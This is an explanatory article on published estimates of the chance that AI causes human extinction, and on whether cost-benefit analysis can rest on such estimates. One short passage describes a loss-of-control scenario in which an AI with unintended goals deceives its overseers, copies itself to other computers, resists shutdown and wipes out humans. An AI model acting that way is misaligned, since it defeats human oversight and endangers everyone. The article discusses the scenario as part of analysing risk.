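# Estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction, and how far policy should rest on them

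## What the estimates say and what policy asks of them

An extinction estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans within a stated period. Researchers and company executives have offered many figures of roughly this kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists individuals' estimates ranging from 0% (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). AI has never caused an extinction or anything close to one, so nobody can check these numbers against past cases. People still use them to argue for or against laws and pauses in AI development, and they disagree about how much weight governments should give them.

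Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which, like his former employer OpenAI, builds the most capable AI models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), agreed with him: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the smartest people, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years, as Axios'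 *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Of the three, only Hubinger gave a probability, and he presented it as his own opinion.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and reporters began to ask what a figure like Hubinger's means, as in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It said that people outside hear the figure as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

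Boeing could calculate such a number from flights and component failures, but Hubinger has no comparable data. His figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he believes something, and Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard method for arriving at one. His figure is therefore much less firmly grounded than an accident rate, but someone who cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 40% has little reason to feel safer than someone who is sure it is 10%. Critics explained the figure as Anthropic's way of advertising the power of its products a few weeks before selling shares to the public. That may have been a motive, but it can't explain why people with no product to sell give similar figures.

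### Figures about different events

The best known of those people is Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI. In December 2024, a presenter on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked whether he had changed his mind about an AI apocalypse, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." NDTV reported this as the chance of human extinction within thirty years. In the words it quotes, Hinton gives the range but doesn't mention extinction or a time period.

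Hinton has also given 10% to 20% as the chance that AI systems take over, in another interview quoted by Fortune, and called that a "wild guess". A takeover might or might not kill everyone, and the range is wide enough to fit either view. In August 2026, he gave 10% to 20% again on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is reporting a gut feeling, as Scribner recounts in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He had earlier been even more guarded, putting the chance of AI wiping out humanity somewhere between zero and 100 percent when asked for a figure (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*).

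At an Axios conference on 17 September 2025, the host asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Amodei said he hates the term, then put 25% on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably offering rough odds. In the remarks Axios quotes, he didn't mention extinction or give a time period.

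Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, will only say that the probability is "not zero". "Anything beyond that is just me guessing," she told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Royle also repeats Amodei's 25% estimate and says "the future" in it means "our existence", which is a narrower claim than Amodei made on stage.

| Person | Date and place | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
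|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 8–9 September 2026, post on X | above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | human extinction, in NDTV's words | 30 years, in NDTV's words | none given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 17 September 2025, Axios conference | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given |
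| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | 6 August 2026, *Fortune* interview | "not zero" | human extinction | none given | none given |

Only Hubinger stated an event, a period and a number in his own words. Amodei's phrase could cover what researchers call an existential catastrophe, and perhaps milder outcomes. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or control; Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Many existential catastrophes would leave billions of people alive, so a person can consistently put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and the chance of extinction at 2%. The term P(doom) obscures this difference because some people use it for literal extinction and others, as Scribner points out, for the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

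The condition column is empty, and that hides a second ambiguity. An unconditional probability is the chance that something happens, all things considered. A conditional probability is the chance that it happens if something else does. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, spoke conditionally that week. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". His sentence contains two conditions, and the event at the end of it falls short of extinction. To get from a conditional figure to an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the probability of the condition. With $E$ for extinction within ten years and $S$ for the arrival of superintelligence in that time,

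$$P(E) = P(S)\,P(E \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(E \mid \text{not } S).$$

Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of killing everyone. Another thinks it has a 12.5% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, an 80% chance of killing everyone. If both regard the risk without superintelligence as negligible, both will put the probability that AI causes extinction at 10%, but they would probably want different policies. The first has some reason to spend money on making superintelligence safer, while the second has more reason to stop anyone from building it.

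Forecasters also rarely say what response to the danger they assume. Hinton said in the early interview that people would try to develop AI so that it doesn't wipe them out "if we're sensible", but that the political system made him doubt they would be sensible. A forecaster who answers "10%" may be assuming new laws, or may be assuming that governments do nothing. A minister choosing a policy needs the probability of extinction both with the policy and without it, and none of the four people in the table gave both.

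### How AI could cause extinction

Most accounts describe two routes to extinction. In the first, people lose control. AI systems take over the work of improving AI and do it faster than their makers can follow, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The resulting system has goals nobody intended. It deceives its overseers, copies itself to other computers and resists being shut down. It treats humans as an obstacle and is skilled enough at hacking or designing pathogens to wipe them out. In the second, people stay in control of AI but misuse it to make a biological weapon, or to attack the infrastructure that keeps populations alive, which they could not have done alone. Optimists quoted by the L.A. Times reply that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, which would give people a chance to intervene. They add that societies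 have long fixed such problems as they emerge, as they did with the Y2K computer bug.

### From thirty years to one

Regulators commonly state risks per year, and a forecast over decades has to go through a conversion before anyone can set it beside them. Take the lower end of Hinton's range, 10% over thirty years, and suppose that the risk $r$ is the same in every year. Humanity survives the whole period only if it survives each of the thirty years, so

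$$(1-r)^{30} = 0.9, \qquad r = 1 - 0.9^{1/30} \approx 0.0035,$$

or about 0.35% a year. The upper end, 20%, gives about 0.74%. Hubinger's 10% over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year, and he said "more than". The conversion also shows how much a loosely reported period can distort a figure. The L.A. Times' summary of its own article moved Hubinger's 10% from "the next decade" to "this decade", which leaves a little over four years at most and more than doubles the yearly risk.

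The disagreement between Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates comes from assuming that the annual risk is constant, which is a poor assumption for AI. A constant 0.35% to 0.74% a year gives 3.5% to 7.2% over the first ten years, well short of Hubinger's figure. A constant rate suits asteroid strikes, where the same mechanism operates every year, but the danger that worries Hubinger comes from machines that don't exist yet. In a follow-up post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he said that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Scribner cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* for a similar judgement, that current systems cannot cause a loss of control.

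If that is right, the yearly risk starts near zero and climbs as the systems improve. It might fall later if people learn to control them. A risk of 2.1% a year for five years and zero for the other twenty-five also comes to 10% over thirty years. If Hinton expects most of the danger to come early, his range is quite consistent with Hubinger's figure.

How the risk is spread over time affects what a government should do and when. If the risk is constant, each year of delay in adopting an effective safeguard adds the same 0.35% risk. If it is concentrated in certain years, delay adds no risk until those years begin, and then adds a great deal. Work on a safeguard that takes several years to build would then have to start before there is any danger to observe, and nobody can say with confidence which years would be dangerous.

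### A priority without a number

The best-known policy claim in this debate contains no probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" and names pandemics and nuclear war as examples. More than 350 people had signed by early June, according to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023). They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as well as Amodei, who later gave a figure of 25%, and Ibrahim, who later refused to give any figure.

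They could do so because the sentence sets the priority by comparing AI with other risks. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because pandemics have happened before. Grey and Segerie put the deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million, and a health ministry can prepare for the next pandemic without believing that it could cause extinction. The case for ranking AI beside pandemics has to rest on something else, which could be a probability multiplied by the size of the loss or an argument that does not require a probability.

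The first question is what priority a given figure would justify if everybody accepted it. The usual tool is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance still amounts to 800,000. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with its expected benefits in money, starts from such products. Because they stay large even when the probability is small, it matters a great deal whether the probability can be trusted at all.

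The other question is what to do when the evidence cannot fix a probability. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on probabilities for the outcomes, or cannot give any. Andreessen and Yampolskiy disagree widely about the probability, and Ibrahim would not give *Fortune* a figure. Part of the difficulty is unknown unknowns, possibilities that no estimate includes because nobody has thought of them. A forecaster who adds up the chances of an engineered pathogen and an AI takeover leaves out every unforeseen route to extinction, along with every unforeseen development that might make people safer. Ibrahim made a related point when she cited the Covid-19 pandemic as a reminder that catastrophic risks aren't always the ones people see coming. Although she won't give a figure, she thinks it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential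 risk".

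## The case for acting on the estimates through ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some economists and philosophers argue that even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade or two would put the risk near the top of a government's priorities. That probability is a tenth of both Hubinger's figure and the low end of Hinton's range. Their argument uses the method American agencies already apply to road safety and counts only the deaths of people now alive, so it doesn't depend on valuing future generations. Counting only the living also limits the stakes, so the argument can't be used to make a vanishingly small probability outweigh everything else.

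### What a small cut in risk is worth

The method rests on the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to value small cuts in the risk of death, not the life of a particular person. Economists estimate how much people will pay to reduce their chance of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000, and scale that up to the value of preventing one expected death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that economists can either ask people or look at what they pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on the wage studies.

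In a New York Times example quoted in the blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), employers must pay lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. A thousand such people would together give up $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Official figures are much higher. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Many authors round to $10 million.

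At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than American GDP per head of about $85,000. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this compares one year's income with the value of a whole remaining life, perhaps forty years or more. If the danger arrives once in the next ten to twenty years, people can spread the payment over that period, and 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate.

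That assumes the money removes the whole risk. Jones built a model to find out how much a country should spend when the money removes only part of it.

### How much to spend each year

The model describes one representative person who has to decide how much to spend on safety before a danger arrives. She has income $y$, spends $x$ of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and kills everyone with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth $V$, which she discounts by a factor $\beta$ because it lies in the future. She chooses $x$ to maximize

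$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V,$$

where $u(c)$ is the satisfaction, or utility, she gets from consuming $c$.

A little more spending on safety costs her some consumption now and buys a slightly better chance of having a future. She should go on spending until the two are equal in value. That is the first-order condition, $u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$. With $s$ for the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges it as

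$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta(x) \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. It is multiplied by the risk and by the value of the rest of a life, measured in years of consumption.

Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. For the other two factors Jones picks values he regards as low. He takes a risk of 1%, although the median AI researcher in a large survey he cites gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For effectiveness he takes 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk by a hundredth of 1%. The product is

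$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%,$$

and he concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

Effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises, so to find the best level Jones has to specify how. With $\delta_0$ for the risk if nobody spends anything and $\varphi$ for the share of it that money can eliminate, he assumes

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x},$$

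where $N$ people each spend $x$ and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the money works. Each further dollar eliminates less than the one before. In his baseline the risk is 1%, the danger is ten years away and money can eliminate at most half of the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, which brings the risk from 1% down to 0.75%. The model then gives 15.8% of GDP, every year for ten years, as the best level of spending. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%.

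| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of what money can eliminate, instead of half | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
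| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew them at random: the risk, from 0% to 2%; the share of that risk that can be eliminated, from 0% to 100%; and the value of a life, from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. But each run finds the best spending for somebody who knows the true inputs, and a government has to pick one budget without knowing them.

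The best spending was zero in a third of the runs. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives a rough test that multiplies three numbers: the share of the eliminable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to be rid of that risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the country should spend nothing. At baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It drops to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1%, and it also falls below one if the spending is a fifth as effective. So the model doesn't justify spending on every extinction risk above zero.

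The large percentages seem inconsistent with the simple calculation that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units in the working paper, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Counting all ten years reduces the optimal spending at baseline to zero and the 1.8% lower bound to about 0.18%.

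This correction, which Jones doesn't make, weakens his numbers more than his conclusion. At 0.18% of GDP, the United States would spend about $56 billion a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated world spending on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". By January 2026 he was saying, in Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". If his guess of 0.01 for effectiveness is anywhere near right, it supports that last remark, but justifying $310 billion a year would take a good deal more.

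### The Covid-19 benchmark

Jones also makes an argument that doesn't use the model. Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, and Americans cut their economic activity so much to avoid it that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so spending a similar amount to reduce it might be worthwhile.

Jones says the analogy has many limits and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow suggests it was low. They found that, with a mortality rate of 0.44%, society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Still, the comparison shows that a rich country will give up a noticeable share of its income in response to a risk of death well below 1%.

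The comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic is less helpful for judging what the money would buy. In 2020 people knew that staying at home would slow the spread of the virus, and they could track deaths and adjust their response. No equivalent measure is known to work for AI, except perhaps to stop building it, which would mean giving up whatever benefits AI would have brought.

### A costed package

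Shulman and Thornley ask a question closer to the one a finance ministry would ask, which is whether a particular list of measures is worth its price. Their list covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take their probabilities for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

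$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%.$$

A 17% risk of catastrophe per century, spread evenly over ten decades, is about 1.85% per decade. World population should stay under nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills five billion people would have at least a 5/9 chance of killing any given person. That puts each person's risk at about 1.03% per decade. Some Americans will die of something else first, which lowers the average American's risk to about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

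Two of these steps are shaky for AI. First, Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which can leave most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley count all of it as mass death. Second, spreading the risk evenly over ten decades again assumes that it is constant. They acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI may be more than a decade away, but think better preparation by then would partly offset the greater danger.

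Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and they claim the package would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million a life. They conservatively assume that the government pays everything up front and that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate in the government's guidance. It is still worth $646 billion, of which about 80%, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

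With inputs they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs, even counting only American lives. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

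The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and for the package as a whole it probably is, because most of the money goes to pandemic measures. They argue that these measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks the size of Covid-19, which come about once a century, so this part of the case doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented.

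AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, so a favorable result for the whole package is little evidence that the AI spending is worthwhile. But on the same conservative assumptions, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

### Leaving out future generations

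Both arguments leave out the loss of future lives, which many people who worry about extinction consider the worst part of it. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with making humanity's distant future go well, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to this argument but think a democratic government shouldn't base policy on it.

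One reason is that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The other is that the argument would justify too much, because if the loss is nearly limitless, it is worth almost any sacrifice by the living to make extinction very slightly less likely. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from mildly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund it. Voters would remove that government, and Shulman and Thornley think there are also moral objections to imposing such a policy on citizens who don't want it.

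*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by researchers at Taiwan's National Chung-Hsing University, instead uses a baseline that gives every future generation equal weight, with no discounting and a timescale of a million years. The benefits then depend heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last, which is even harder to estimate than the risk.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because most of the best measures against extinction are also good value for people alive today, and further measures add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system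 had already halved the chance that an escaped pathogen destroys civilization, the same laboratories would cut the total risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

They would let governments fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, up to the amount citizens are willing to give. Five dollars a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year.

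### Low forecasts and the break-even point

A sceptic may reply that 1% a decade is far too high, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced lower estimates. Over four months, more than 200 people forecast the risk of catastrophes. They included superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. AI specialists put it at 1.1% and 3%.

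An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to these forecasts, with $7 million a life and a 3% discount rate. Eliminating a hundredth of the superforecasters' estimated risk of extinction from AI by 2050 would avert about 1,100 expected American deaths and be worth $3.4 billion to the United States. For AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, which the same forecasters thought much likelier, the same proportional reduction would be worth $8.4 billion, or about $300 million a year. The post acknowledges that its workings were not checked, but the $3.4 billion does follow from its inputs.

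So a low forecast can still justify spending billions, provided the money really does eliminate a hundredth of the risk. How demanding that condition is depends on the size of the risk, as a worked example shows. The numbers are round ones chosen for illustration, and none of the authors above uses them. A programme costs $10 billion a year for 30 years, $300 billion in all. It protects 340 million people, and a life is worth $10 million. Everyone's life together is therefore worth $3,400 trillion, and the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by

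$$\frac{300 \text{ billion}}{3{,}400 \text{ trillion}} \approx 0.009 \text{ percentage points}.$$

That is 30,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of about $29 a person each year.

| Risk of extinction without the programme | Share of the risk it must eliminate to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 88% |

The programme pays for itself by eliminating less than a thousandth of the risk if that risk is 10%, but it has to eliminate nearly all of the risk if it is 0.01%. The same budget is an easy decision in the top row and a very bad bet in the bottom one, so the size of the loss does not remove the need to argue about probabilities here.

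The example leaves out discounting. If the deaths would all come at the end of the thirty years and the government discounts costs and benefits at 3% a year, the break-even reduction rises to about 0.014 percentage points. That is still a trivial part of a 10% risk, but if the risk is only 0.01%, such a programme could not break even by eliminating it entirely.

A programme that breaks even also isn't necessarily a top priority, since a government has other uses for the money. If the programme eliminates a tenth of the risk, its benefit at a 10% risk is $34 trillion, more than a hundred times the cost, and few public programmes could compete. At a 0.01% risk, the benefit is $34 billion, about a ninth of the cost.

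### What the money buys

In all of these calculations, the benefit comes from reducing the risk, and the size of the risk only limits how large that reduction can be. Spending on prevention would be wasted against a 20% chance of extinction that no policy could change, but a cheap rule would easily be worth adopting if it halved a 0.1% chance. People who cite a high p(doom) as a reason to spend money leave out how much the spending would reduce the risk, which is the hardest part to estimate.

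Jones assumes a much smaller effect from spending than Shulman and Thornley do. In his baseline, $100 billion of US spending lowers a 1% risk by about 0.001 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.025 points for the same money, more than twenty times as much. The break-even programme needs a reduction of 0.003 points per $100 billion, so it fails on Jones's assumption and passes easily on theirs. Their package mostly targets pandemics, where people have some experience of what works, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI safety research to match it. There is no good reason to accept Jones's baseline either. He says his effectiveness figure of 0.01 "seems plausible", and his simulations let the share of eliminable risk that a year's GDP would remove range from 0% to 99%.

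In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company whose most advanced system, without protection, would be 57 times as dangerous as a regulator allows. To meet the limit, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all the company's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months, and the company has at most 30 before a rival might catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. Because "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard," Gan took the inputs from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

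Jones's equation also leaves out the possibility that spending increases the risk. For example, research that makes an AI system more reliable may also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

The defenders' best reply is that they only need to show that a few billion dollars of safety research would remove a small fraction of a percent of the problem, not that it would solve it. This reply is strong when the risk is 10%, because it is hard to believe that $10 billion a year of competent work would achieve less than a thousandth of what is needed. It gets weaker as the risk falls, and at 0.01% it fails.

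*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals will harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to help them. Cost-benefit analysis can accommodate this objection, since anyone who thinks such a system might well leave people alone can enter a lower probability of extinction.

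### Stretching the value of a life

The $100,000 at the start of the argument comes from multiplying a value that economists derived from risks of around 1 in 10,000 by a risk of 1 in 100. People can't keep paying at the same rate for larger reductions in risk, because they run out of money. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) works out what the standard theory implies for somebody with $60,000 and a value of statistical life of $10 million. That person would pay about $990 to lower this year's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, $9,200 to lower it by 1 in 1,000, and $48,600 to lower it by 1 in 100. The last figure is about half of the $100,000. It drops to $31,100 if willingness to pay falls faster as people get poorer, at the high end of existing estimates. Hammitt doubts even the $48,600, because a household like that already spends nearly all of its income on housing,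 food, transport and other ordinary expenses.

Jones's quick sum doesn't allow for this, but his full model partly does, because each dollar his representative person gives up hurts more than the last. Someone can also afford to pay more over ten or twenty years than Hammitt's household can in one. So the $100,000 figure is probably too high, but by a factor of two or three rather than a hundred.

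The objection has little force against a modest programme. The $10 billion a year in the worked example has to lower each person's risk by 0.009 percentage points, which is close to the 1 in 10,000 for which economists have evidence. It costs each person about $880 over thirty years, and Hammitt's household would pay $990. The objection is stronger when someone uses the same value to justify spending 5% or 15% of GDP.

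For very large risks, the value can rise instead. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* notes that people would pay far more than the usual rate to avoid certain death or a high probability of it. Wealth still limits what they can pay, but by Hammitt's figures, a person with only an even chance of surviving the year would pay $57,700 of her $60,000 to raise that chance by one percentage point, since she may not live to spend the money anyway.

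No such limit applies to the compensation people would demand for accepting a risk. According to slides published by ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, that compensation could be infinite when the risk is large. Cost-benefit analysis of AI usually measures what the public would pay to be safer. If a few companies are imposing the risk on everyone else, it could just as well measure the compensation the public would demand, and many people would refuse any amount.

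The deaths also differ from the ones economists have studied. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks that kill people one at a time and leave their families and a functioning country behind. Hammitt thinks a dreaded, catastrophic and poorly understood risk may deserve a higher value, but finds only weak evidence on how much higher it should be.

Some critics reject the value of a statistical life even for small risks. One blog post quotes the lumberjack example to attack it. Its author agrees with the economist Peter Dorman that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. If Dorman is right, the American figures lose their main support, although surveys that ask people directly would remain.

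Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the lives its new clean-air rules would save by cutting fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency explained that its dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted and said it would look for other techniques. Researchers have decades of health records from places with cleaner and dirtier air. If that evidence is too uncertain to support a dollar figure, then an extinction estimate that its own author calls a gut feeling certainly is too.

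W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than forty years ago, thinks the agency has made a serious mistake. He told reporters that giving up such figures would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation, according to Carrier Management (2026). He also said the new approach assigns zero value to the lives a rule is expected to save. A finance ministry would likewise be assigning zero value to the lives at risk if it left extinction out of its cost-benefit analysis because nobody can estimate it well.

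## The case that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy

The cost-benefit case needs a probability of extinction, and Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no existing estimate is reliable enough for governments to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society. But they argue that nobody has justified that figure or any other, and that such figures mislead people, who assume that a number must come from a method.

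They object to governments basing policy on these particular estimates. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts for their own decisions, and they largely agree that it makes sense in principle to put a probability on a unique event. But they say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

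### No past cases to count

Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they come from past observations. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, perhaps those of the same age in the same city. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the insurer estimates a frequency. Someone has to choose the class, and different choices give different estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data, which an insurer can tolerate.

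Choosing a reference class gets harder as events become more unusual. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, defends using reference classes even for events that look unique. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work in geopolitics. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. Forecasts of extinction mostly depend on those two questions.

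In a reply to the essay, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, pointed out that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class, and that governments have to think about them anyway. Armies have used nuclear weapons in only one war, and one nuclear policy expert she cites compares forecasting their next use to predicting the 2024 American presidential election from the results of elections before 1804. He still thinks forecasting is worth trying, because it makes people ask which events would raise the danger.

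That is a good reason to do the exercise, but a weaker one to rely on the resulting number. Nuclear forecasters also have more evidence, including known arsenals and a record of crises that stopped short of war. AI forecasters don't yet have any cases of people succeeding or failing at controlling a superintelligence.

### No theory to calculate from

Someone with a reliable model of how something works can calculate a probability without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from a Sherlock Holmes story. If a thief knows that a jewel is inside one of six identical plaster busts and smashes them in random order, we can calculate the chance that the next bust contains it. But Narayanan and Kapoor think such models almost never exist for extinction risks.

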